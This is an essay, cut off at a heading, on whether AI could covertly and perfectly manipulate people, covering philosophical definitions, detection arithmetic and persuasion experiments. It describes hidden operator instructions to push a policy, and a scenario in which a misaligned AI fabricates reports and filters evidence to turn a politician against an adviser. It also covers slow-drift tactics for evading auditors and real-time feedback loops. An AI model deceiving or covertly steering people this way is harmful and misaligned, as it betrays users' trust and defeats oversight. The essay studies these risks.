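# Covert manipulation of people by AI: whether it could be perfect, and what transparency, audits and reversibility can do against it

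## What covert manipulation is and what would make it perfect

Covert manipulation is steering what a person believes, wants or does while hiding the aim or the method from them. Advertisers, propagandists and con artists practised it long before computers. Artificial intelligence makes it possible on a larger scale, because one company can now hold private conversations with millions of people at once and can change what its system tells them with a few lines of text that no user sees.

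Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help with a household budget. She opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. The company that runs the chatbot favours the policy and has added a hidden instruction to bring up basic income and argue for it where it fits naturally, at most once per conversation. The chatbot gives her a sound budget. Near the end, it adds that a guaranteed monthly payment would spare households like hers much of this work. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built and tested a chatbot very similar to this one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

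Everything in that reply could be true, and she can read all of it, but she cannot see why it includes the remark about basic income.

### Influence, persuasion, deception and coercion

Influence is the broadest term, covering any change that a message or a system causes in what a person believes, wants or does. Persuasion is influence through reasons or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. If the chatbot had announced that its operator supports a basic income and then argued for it, it would have been persuading her.

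Coercion restricts a person's options without interfering with her thinking. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe it as constraining someone's options until only one rational course remains. A chatbot that withheld the budget until she signed a petition would be making a weak attempt at coercion. Deception creates false beliefs, as the chatbot would if it invented a study. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, because manipulation can also use true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who tells you about recent, real plane crashes to keep you off a flight.

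Researchers disagree about what "persuasion" covers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) applies the word to both rational and manipulative influence, partly because anyone told to change another person's mind will probably use both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the word the same way. It calls its measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because the measure cannot separate changes caused by manipulation from those caused by fair argument. So a large persuasion effect in an experiment is not, on its own, evidence of manipulation.

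### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. An influence is covert if its target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This definition fits the common experience of feeling played after discovering the influence, and it clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

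In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk explains why it seems necessary to define manipulation as covert. If the target plainly sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring the influence to be hidden keeps manipulation distinct from both.

Klenk nevertheless thinks the view is false, and collects cases of open manipulation. A father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. She feels guilty and cancels, and the guilt trip can work even if both know what he is doing. An office worker drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, openly hopes for a relapse, and wins the promotion they both wanted. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, recognises the baby-product adverts that become more frequent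 as she nears thirty, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases like the guilt trip, the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, and that once the target knows about the influence, the knowledge becomes an ordinary part of her deliberation. That seems right about a salesman whose flattery the customer sees through, but wrong about Zaire, who understood the advertisers' method and motive from the start and found that this did not help. Other philosophers have suggested that manipulation requires hiding the intention behind the influence, rather than the influence itself. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) offers the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides nothing.

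Klenk also argues, without relying on intuitions about cases, that manipulation need not be hidden. If it had to be, it would stop being manipulation once the target uncovered it. Whether the salesman manipulated his customer would then depend on how alert or lucky the customer was. Victims would bear part of the blame for successful manipulation, and governments would have an excuse to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

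Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three things that manipulation might have to hide to be covert: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and the way the message came about. In the budget chat, the user can see the argument and that a machine wrote it, but not the operator's purpose, which a label reading "AI-generated" would not reveal.

In Klenk's own account, the fault lies in how the influencer chooses a method. One party manipulates another when it tries to make her do, think or feel something and disregards whether its method reveals any reasons she has to do so. Klenk first called this carelessness, but that suggested laziness, and manipulators are often painstaking. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, now calls it indifference. A politician who offers voters sound arguments only because they win votes is still manipulating them.

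Klenk accepts that the account makes much selling and a good deal of parenting manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but it means a regulator cannot use the definition alone to decide what to forbid. Philosophers have not settled on a rival definition either. Some of those discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept.

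Zaire's case is the part of this dispute that matters most for covert manipulation by AI. If her case is possible, then noticing an influence is not the same as being free of it.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Carroll and colleagues consider systems that, unlike the chatbot in the opening case, have no operator with a plan. They sort the possible definitions of manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

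A system has an incentive towards a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can map incentives with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows run from the system's decisions, through what those decisions affect, to the reward. If a path from decision to reward passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state of mind. For example, a feed might choose which post to show at each moment and earn a reward for each click. If training maximises the sum of all later clicks, the feed has an incentive to turn the user into someone who clicks more. It has no such incentive if training maximises only the next click, because the user's mood next month doesn't affect that reward.

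A system may not act on an incentive because it is too weak or has had too little training, so Carroll and colleagues add intent as a criterion. In their sense, a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One proposed check is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether it adapts to keep influencing the person. There is no agreed test, and several candidates require access to the system's internal model of the world, which is hard to get for language models.

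Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Harm is the hardest element of manipulation to define. A natural definition is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. But people change anyway, so somebody has to decide what she would have become without the system and whether that would have been better. These questions have no neutral answer when they concern politics. Leaving harm out makes the definition too broad, because it could then include software that chooses maths exercises, which also works by changing what is in students' heads, even though students want it to.

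Manipulation can arise by accident. Language models can imitate the manipulation that fills the human writing they learn from. Training on human approval rewards answers people like, and they may like a confident answer even when it is wrong. Engagement targets can lead a video service to favour long series that people finish only because they have already spent hours on them. Klenk describes software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically installs the one that sells more. That version may trick people, and the owner may never have looked at why it sold more.

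### Would she endorse it on reflection?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation without requiring intent or covertness. The only test is whether a statement leads the hearer away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", in which she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the question. Tarsney does not assume that the hearer reasons well. The conditions are deliberately modest so that researchers could roughly recreate them with real people and observe the results.

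A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse if she were fully informed. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from the behaviour she would endorse if fully informed. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and would give it 0.6 if fully informed. A message that lowers her probability to 0.2 is deceptive. A message that raises it to 0.95 is also deceptive, because she is now 0.35 away from her informed view instead of 0.3. A message that raises it to 0.5 is not deceptive, because it brings her closer to that view.

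The standard is the person's own informed judgement, not the truth as a developer sees it, because Tarsney does not want AI companies to manipulate people, even for those people's own good. But Tarsney estimates that properly checking a single model against this standard would take thousands of hours of human work, and so proposes less laborious safeguards, chiefly fuller labelling and software that adds context to misleading statements.

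These accounts agree less than one might expect about the budget chat. For Susser and colleagues the hidden purpose is what condemns it, along with the use of a moment when the woman is off her guard, and a clear notice at the top of the conversation would go most of the way to curing it. On Klenk's account a notice would cure nothing. The instruction selects openings by whether the topic fits, not by whether she will see her reasons better there. (In the version that Velez and colleagues tested, the chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so reasons can hardly have settled which side it took.)

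Of Carroll and colleagues' features of manipulation, covertness is clear in this case, intent is fairly clear, and incentive and harm are doubtful. The company has a motive, but the model's training need not have rewarded it for changing anyone's mind about basic income, and whether the woman is worse off depends on what one thinks of the policy. On Tarsney's account, the remark was manipulative if she would oppose a basic income after a week with the evidence. If she would support one, the remark moved her towards her own considered view and was not manipulative, however sneaky it was.

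That last result seems incomplete as an account of what is wrong with hidden instructions. A company that secretly steers its customers wrongs them even when it steers them towards good choices. Akbulut and colleagues allow for this by separating process harm, which comes from trying to bypass someone's judgement, from outcome harm, which comes from the results for that person. They measured the two separately and found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

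### What perfection would require

Perfect manipulation by an AI could concern a single belief and use only ordinary conversation. It need not be as drastic as the cases philosophers sometimes imagine when they write about free will, in which a manipulator rewires all or most of a person's mind by brain surgery or magic. To be perfect, the manipulation would have to meet five conditions at once.

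Perfect covert manipulation would be strong, moving people a long way on the matter in question. It would also reach nearly everyone it targeted. A high average effect does not guarantee this, because a few people moving a lot can produce the same average as everyone moving a little. The effect would last after the conversation ended. Neither the targets nor journalists, auditors or rival companies would notice the manipulation, and nobody would effectively counteract it by ignoring the advice, leaving the service, arguing back or shutting the system down.

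The last two conditions are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. Zaire noticed the manipulation but could not resist it. A voter who hears equally strong messages from both sides may end up where she began without suspecting either.

Manipulation that fails any of the conditions is imperfect but can still do a great deal of damage, so evidence against perfect manipulation is not evidence of safety. A fraud that 99 people in 100 ignore can ruin the one who doesn't. A shift of one percentage point among ten million voters is 100,000 people, and Velez and colleagues say effects about that small could matter in a close election.

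### How researchers measure it

To measure how far a system moves people, researchers randomly assign them to use the manipulative system or join a control group. Apart from luck, the groups then differ only in what the researchers did to them, so a later gap between their average attitudes is the effect. The size of that effect depends on what the control group does instead. Velez and colleagues gave theirs the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards, so their results show how much more a conversation moves people than slanted reading does, and probably understate its effect compared with no message at all.

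Studies use different questionnaires, so to compare them researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of attitudes in the group. In Velez and colleagues' survey, one openly persuasive conversation moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or 0.36 SD. To express the effect in percentage points, which are easier to picture, the same researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and everything else as a no. The conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot had argued, with a margin of error of about four points. SDs don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate, because the shift in votes depends partly on how many people are near the line between yes and no. The hidden instruction's effect of 0.034 SD came to about 1 percentage point, whereas scaling down in proportion from the open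 conversation would have given 2.

Whether people notice manipulation needs a separate measure, the detection rate, which is the share of influenced people, or of manipulative messages, that a person or a tool correctly identifies. It means little without the rate of false alarms, since a user who suspected every chatbot of manipulation would catch every case. Carroll and colleagues point out that questionnaires are also difficult to rely on, because asking people whether a system has changed them inclines them to say yes. Velez and colleagues dealt with this by also asking users of the unmodified chatbot whether it was trying to persuade them, and comparing the answers. A gap between the groups shows that some people sensed something, but not how many did or whether they knew what the chatbot was arguing for.

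## Arguments for and against the possibility of perfect manipulation

The main argument against perfect manipulation is that it would be discovered and that other people would oppose it. An AI that set out to manipulate the public would first need people's attention, which is scarce, and then their trust, which they do not readily give to strangers. People differ, so a method that worked on some would fail on others, and pushing harder would make it easier to notice. Rivals would argue back. The AI would also have few ways to learn what had changed anyone's mind, and it would have to work through words, pictures or rankings that somebody could see and report.

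Different writers defend parts of this argument, but none seems to have published all of it. The closest is a long interview that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gave in 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Mercier studies how people decide whom to believe, and thinks they err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. He acknowledged that language models were outside his expertise.

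### Getting heard and being believed

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon accepts that chatbots change minds when researchers pay people to talk to them, but argues that outside such studies it is difficult to get someone's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold.

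Mercier makes the same point about the cost of propaganda. Anyone can hire a writer to produce an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars. Getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook costs much more, and perhaps one in a hundred of those who click will finish it. AI cuts the cost of writing, which was never the main expense. An estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which Simon cites, is consistent with this. Including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter cost $48 to $75 with a language model, against $100 with traditional campaign methods. A saving of between a quarter and a half would help a campaign but hardly transform politics.

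Scarce attention mainly limits how many people a manipulator can reach, and it is a much weaker barrier for an assistant that people already consult. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a budget has given it their attention before it says anything about basic income. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people will come to defer to such systems while advertisers buy control over the systems' biases. Even then, the operator needs the right subject to come up. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

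A manipulator must also be believed, and Mercier's case that this is difficult begins with evolution. If receivers in any form of animal communication lost out on average by listening, evolution would favour those that stopped, and the communication would die out. Humans rely on each other's word for almost everything, so they must be fairly good at telling whom and what to believe. Mercier thinks humans became more open to information as they became better at checking it, contrary to the common picture of an arms race in which gullible ancestors slowly learned suspicion. A chimpanzee will usually ignore a person who points to help it find something, and our distant ancestors were probably more like chimpanzees than like us.

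Mercier uses the term "open vigilance" for the way people evaluate what they are told. They ask whether a claim is plausible given what they know, whether the argument for it is sound, and whether its source has a reputation to lose. When they cannot check, they mostly keep the opinion they had. So if AI filled the world with polished fakes and no trustworthy institution separated them from genuine material, Mercier would expect people to change their minds less than they do now.

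Mercier's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that evolved instincts can fail in a new environment, as the taste for calories does where high-calorie snacks are everywhere. Mercier replied that even overweight people typically miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But a small surplus is enough to make someone overweight if it continues for years, and a slight, steady bias in what people hear could also add up over time.

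A more serious difficulty is that a manipulative AI may be one that people already have good reason to trust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay posted to an online forum in 2026, argues that people should imagine a persuasive AI as an adviser who has been right hundreds of times and whom they have benefited from trusting, and that they are wrong to imagine a salesman. Someone who checks that adviser's record will find it excellent, so vigilance would work as Mercier describes and still miss the occasional lie.

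Wariness therefore limits how much an unfamiliar source can influence people, but it weakens as a system earns trust. It also gives little protection against a good argument for one side. Mercier himself says that strong enough arguments produce the most dramatic changes of mind.

### One method and many people

A guilt trip that persuades one daughter to stay home would make another leave sooner. If people differ this much in what moves them, no single method will work on nearly everyone, and each failure gives somebody a chance to notice the manipulation. A manipulator could respond by tailoring the method to each person, which Mercier accepts could help. He assumes that the philosopher Peter Singer would convert many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections.

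But tailored messages don't spread well. Much persuasion happens in two steps, from the media or the government to some people, and then from them to others as they discuss what they have read. A tailored message stops after the first step, because an argument that appeals to only one person doesn't persuade her friends when she repeats it. This partly helps a manipulator who values secrecy, since nobody else examines an argument that isn't passed on.

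People may not differ as much as this premise requires. Simon describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, with more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics made them only slightly more persuasive. Including more facts helped more. Perhaps much the same things sway most people. But the result is an average, so it doesn't show whether the messages swayed nearly everyone.

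Another premise is that influence becomes harder to hide as it gets stronger. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted a sizeable effect would have to argue openly, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. An operator might therefore achieve strong influence or unnoticed influence, but perfect manipulation would require both.

This is the most important premise in the argument, and it is easy to overstate. People notice clumsiness, but clumsy additions are only one way to make a message more forceful. An operator can remove some of the clumsiness, as Velez and colleagues did by having a second model delete closing paragraphs in which the remark about basic income looked forced. An operator can also select facts more cleverly without making the tone more insistent.

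Noticing pressure does not always reduce it, either. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Kellogg and colleagues followed 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG as they worked with a language model. When the employees checked or challenged its answers, the model pushed its suggestions harder, even wrong ones. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

The last obstacle in this group is competition. According to Mercier, the only newspaper in a town can get away with printing something false, but where there are several, the others will expose it. He also expects that if AI makes writing more engaging, reliable outlets will benefit too. Competition affects whether anyone effectively opposes the manipulation. It works best in public, where rivals can see what they need to answer, which they can't do when the manipulation happens in a private conversation about, for example, a household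 budget.

Rivals also need comparable tools. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems beat skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives to win, and warns that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. These results also weaken Jones and Bergen's 2024 suggestion that language models might add little because advertisers and campaigners had already refined their methods.

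A manipulator may need only a slight advantage over its rivals. If two campaigns talk to the same million undecided voters, and one wins over 3% of them and the other 2%, the first comes out 10,000 votes ahead even though it fails to persuade 97% of them.

### How many people would report it

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was obvious to users. A subtler campaign would be harder to spot, but with enough targets, somebody would almost certainly speak up, even if each person were very unlikely to do so.

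Suppose each target notices the manipulation and reports it with probability *q*, independently of all the others. The chance that one target stays silent is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all *N* of them do is (1 − *q*)^*N*. The chance of at least one report is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If one person in 10,000 would report the manipulation (*q* = 0.0001) and the campaign targets 100,000 people, there would be ten reports on average, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.99%. To keep that chance below 5%, the operator would have to reduce *q* to about one in two million.

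If a campaign targets only five senior officials, each with a 5% chance of noticing and reporting it (*q* = 0.05), the chance of at least one report is only about 23%. Each official is 500 times as likely to report the campaign as a member of the public in the first example, but the campaign is still far less likely to be reported because it has so few targets.

These values of *q* are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that targets report independently. In practice, people who see similar messages tend to notice, or fail to notice, for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method has a flaw users can spot. If it does, one user in a hundred reports it, and if it doesn't, nobody does. A randomly chosen target still has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting, but the chance of at least one report among 100,000 targets is now about 1%, compared with more than 99.99% if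 they reported independently. Adding another million targets would not help, because if the method has no flaw users can spot, they would not report it either.

On its own, the remark about basic income in the budget chat looks innocent to almost anyone. The pattern across thousands of conversations would expose the company, because the chatbot keeps returning to one policy and always opposes the user's own view. No single user sees that pattern, but an auditor or a journalist with many accounts could.

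True reports of manipulation must also be distinguishable from false ones. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and its operator targets 100,000 of them. If one user in 10,000 complains of manipulation, whether targeted or not, there will be about 1,000 complaints, of which only about ten are true. Even if targets were ten times as likely to complain as other users, fewer than one complaint in ten would be true.

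Real reports may be rarer than this, and false ones more prominent. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier says that an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents tends to stay quiet for fear of losing the job, while someone who merely believes in a conspiracy has no such fear and posts freely. The people who know most about a hidden instruction are the few engineers who wrote it, and they also have the most to lose by reporting it.

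Vincent Ginis, a professor at VUB in Brussels, points out that cyberattacks eventually become visible, while attacks on people's thinking often do not, even in hindsight, and the people exploited are often the last to realise. Software also has owners who will pay to defend it, whereas nobody owns human attention in that way. These differences are a reason to expect a low *q*, and to expect that few people are paid to follow up the reports that do arrive.

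The arithmetic is therefore good evidence that a crude campaign aimed at millions of people would not be perfect. It is much weaker evidence against a careful campaign, and almost no evidence against one with five targets.

### A few well-placed targets

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes what a campaign against one person might look like. An AI tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. It tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. The AI fabricates a think-tank report in which the adviser's past suggestions turned out badly. Her inbox fills with real and synthetic letters about an issue the adviser told her to ignore. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find.

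She has reasons to believe the AI. The last time she ignored its warnings, about an infrastructure bill, her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. If she now checks everything it tells her, she will work more slowly than rivals who trust their AIs. And because the AI summarises what reaches her, it can leave out or distort whatever the adviser's friends send in the adviser's defence.

The essay argues only that an AI could lead most people to act on something slightly crazy, such as a false charge against a colleague. It rules out convincing them that "1+1 = 3". Governments have already begun to give AI the opportunity for such manipulation. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

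This is the strongest reply to the argument from leaks and contest, because it describes a worrying outcome that doesn't depend on reaching a large public. Of the five conditions, it matters most to strength and to going unnoticed. But a convincing lie needs corroboration, which involves more people who could expose the plot. The think tank's staff would be surprised by a report they never wrote, and some of the letter-writers do not exist. The adviser knows the truth and has good reason to demand a meeting. The essay predicts that the politician would treat such a protest as one argument against many, and cites how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. That may be right about a protest by email, but it seems less likely if an old colleague comes to her office with a diary and two witnesses.

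Another AI might expose the lie, but according to the essay, it might not want to or might not be in a position to see it. If two trusted systems accused each other, the politician might stop believing both, believe only one, or attribute the conflict to an ordinary mistake. The scenario assumes that the AI is already trying to deceive and that officials have taken no precautions. The essay suggests some, such as denying the AI a large memory shared across the government, which would make the false letters and the false report much harder to coordinate.

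### Learning what works

Anyone who wants to get better at manipulation needs to find out which attempts succeeded. Mercier points out that an AI could write a thousand versions of an article and learn nothing if nobody read them. Even when people read them, most never say that they have changed their minds.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, another forum essay, takes the opposite view. It argues that machine learning does best on short tasks that produce a lot of feedback, and that persuading people and keeping them engaged are such tasks.

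Which view is right depends on what the manipulator is trying to change. A shop learns within minutes whether a customer bought the shoes, but a company that wants to change views on basic income has no such signal, and the effect may be tiny. A simple comparison needs about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, the size that Velez and colleagues measured, at the usual 5% significance level. (Velez and colleagues needed fewer because they had asked the same people about their views beforehand.) A large platform has more than enough users, but it would have to survey them about their politics, which would leave records that a court or journalist could find.

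Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, proposes that an AI could get its feedback during the conversation. Rosenberg, of the company Unanimous AI, compares the process to a thermostat, which repeatedly measures a house's temperature and turns the heating on or off to reach a target. In what he calls the AI Manipulation Problem, the system tries to influence a person, detects her reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats until she does what the sponsor paid for.

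His main example involves augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated images and sounds to what the wearer sees and hears. A man thinking of buying a car sits in a coffeehouse. While he looks away, the system adds a couple to the next table, realistic enough to pass for customers. As they chat, the glasses track his gaze, pupils and breathing. Once he starts to listen, the couple begin to praise their new car, and his reactions steer what they say without his knowing it. If he perks up when they mention the engine, they say more about performance, and if his attention drifts when they describe the sound system, they drop the subject.

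Records of his responses over time would also help such a system. He may think he has met dozens of different salespeople, waiters and passers-by, while one company has recorded how he responded to each. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban feedback loops that adjust persuasion to a person's reactions in real time.

The loop counters two premises of the sceptical argument. It adapts to each person, so differences between people matter less, and it supplies the feedback that Mercier thinks is missing. It might also help with secrecy, since a system that can detect interest can presumably detect suspicion and back off. But Rosenberg describes a design and warns about it without reporting any experiment to show how strong the effect would be. The comparison with a thermostat is also flawed, because a thermostat measures the thing it controls, while dilated pupils show only that a person is attentive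 or aroused. He may be listening closely because he thinks the couple are talking nonsense. The loop is most plausible where success is easy to observe, as with a purchase or a donation, and least plausible for a lasting change in someone's convictions.

People who expect superhuman persuasion often point to charismatic humans. Cult leaders have talked followers into giving up their savings, their families and sometimes their lives. If a person can do this, human psychology does not rule out very deep influence. An AI could also talk to each follower individually at any hour.

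These cases show that influence can be strong and lasting, but they fail the other conditions badly. Most people who meet a cult's recruiter walk away, and cults rarely escape notice or opposition. Rasputin had great influence over the last tsar of Russia and his wife, who believed he could help their sick son. But everybody at court knew about it, and a group of nobles murdered him. Leaders also offer their followers company, status and a shared life, which a chatbot can supply only in part.

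Mercier doubts that even a very advanced AI would be much more persuasive than the most charismatic people alive, because the audience's attention would still run out. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in written conversation. The results do not show how much more persuasive AI could become, or whether it would do as well with people who had not been recruited for a study.

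### Slow drift, and exposure that changes nothing

A manipulator could avoid the trade-off between force and secrecy by applying only slight pressure in each conversation. It would mention one more fact that supports the side it favours and leave out one that supports the other. No message would be false or look strange, so a user who studied any single message would find nothing to report.

Whether small daily effects add up to a large one depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each day's conversation moves a person by 0.01 SD, far too little for her to feel. If nothing fades, she will have moved by 3.65 SD after a year, which is an enormous change. If 5% of the accumulated shift fades each day, the shift levels off at 0.2 SD, where the daily loss (5% of 0.2) equals the daily gain. In their eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew with time.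 This is some evidence against steady accumulation, but people may use an assistant for years.

Drift helps the manipulator avoid detection by the targets, who each see one conversation at a time. It helps less against an auditor, who can ask the system the same question from many accounts and count how often it leaves out each fact.

Even if the manipulation came to light, people might still be influenced by it. Zaire, the advertising expert, understood how the baby adverts worked and still felt drawn in by them. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes a "recognition-behaviour gap", in which people can recognise AI-generated content and still let it influence them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. However, that AI relied on evidence, and it is reasonable for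 people to accept good evidence from someone who admits to wanting to persuade them. The result therefore does not show that people would ignore the discovery of a hidden instruction.

These cases count against one step in the argument from leaks, the inference that people who notice manipulation will resist it. They do not help a manipulator stay hidden, and an operator who relies on them has already failed the condition that nobody notices.

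### What would count against each side

The record of exposed campaigns cannot settle the dispute, because it includes only campaigns that somebody noticed, and a perfect one would leave no record. A long list of failures is therefore compatible with a few undiscovered successes. The lack of any known success is not evidence for perfect manipulation either, since both sides would predict it and a harmless system would produce the same result.

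Late discoveries would be more informative. If a court case or leak revealed that a company had strongly influenced millions of users over several years without any user, journalist or rival suspecting it, that would seriously weaken the argument from leaks and contest. If complaints from ordinary users exposed a series of campaigns within weeks, that would support the argument, especially if the campaigns were subtle.

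Experiments can provide better evidence, because the researchers know who received the hidden influence. The sceptics' central claim is that stronger influence is harder to hide. Researchers could test it by giving an AI system hidden instructions of increasing strength for different groups of users, then measuring how far people's attitudes move and how many become suspicious, compared with users of an unmodified system. If stronger instructions moved attitudes further without raising suspicion, the trade-off would be much weaker than sceptics think. The case for perfect manipulation would be weakened most if suspicion rose with the effect across many subjects and models, because perfect manipulation has to be both strong and undetected.

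The claim that feedback will make AI far more persuasive also implies that a system adjusting to each person's reactions should be more persuasive than the same system with a fixed script, and that the gap should widen with practice. If adjusting added little persuasive power even after months of use with a familiar assistant, Rosenberg's loop would look much less dangerous, at least for changing beliefs.

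The claim that an AI could perfectly manipulate a few powerful people is the hardest to test. Nobody can ethically run a secret trial on defence ministers, and volunteers in a simulated government know they are in a study. Researchers can still test parts of the claim, such as whether officials would catch a planted error from an AI adviser that has been right fifty times, or whether a second AI with access to the same files would expose the error.

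## Controlled experiments on open and hidden AI influence

If stronger influence is harder to hide, an AI that conceals its purpose should have less influence on people than one that is open about it. Experiments have now measured how much chatbots sway people when they argue openly and when they have a hidden aim, but rarely on the same question.

### Open persuasion against human experts

The most demanding tests of open persuasion are the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine, but they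 could see that their partner was arguing for one side.

The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human opponents. They selected 87 talented amateurs through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 competitive debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international contest, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

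Compared with the control group, ordinary crowd workers moved people 4.7 points towards their side, the canvassers 6.9, the tournament winners 7.2, the debaters 8.3 and the AI systems about 13. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with 50% more factual claims. Their average effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

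The AI normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims a group made accounts for 89% of the variation in how much it persuaded people. The number of accurate claims accounts for only 75%, which suggests that false claims persuade too. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

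The evidence that volume matters is strong, because the researchers varied length and speed directly. It is less clear why. Each extra claim might persuade people a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person cares about, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, the AI is exploiting a mental shortcut even though it hides nothing.

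The method came from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had found that supplying information was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes, and that the number of checkable claims predicted the effect. Tailoring added little in the large British experiment that Simon described. An AI may therefore not need to know much about someone to change her mind, but it does need to give her a lot of information on the subject, which is a problem for an operator who wants to hide the attempt. A chatbot can't put 37 claims about basic income into a household budget without her noticing, though it could put them into an answer to a question about basic income.

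Changing people's behaviour seems to require something different from changing their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Conversations packed with information were the best at changing attitudes but were less effective at producing action.

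For their fourth experiment against human experts, the researchers therefore told the AI to concentrate on what an individual donation would achieve. Its opponents were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation about 7p above the control group's, and the AI raised it by about 21p, more than three times as much. The participants gave real money, but the amounts were very small and came from a bonus they had received minutes before.

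Most of the influence then faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same policies again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers offered participants in the charity experiment another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. So a single open conversation with a current AI can have a strong effect compared with human persuasion, but one that mostly fades within months.

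### Experts working with an agent that takes sides

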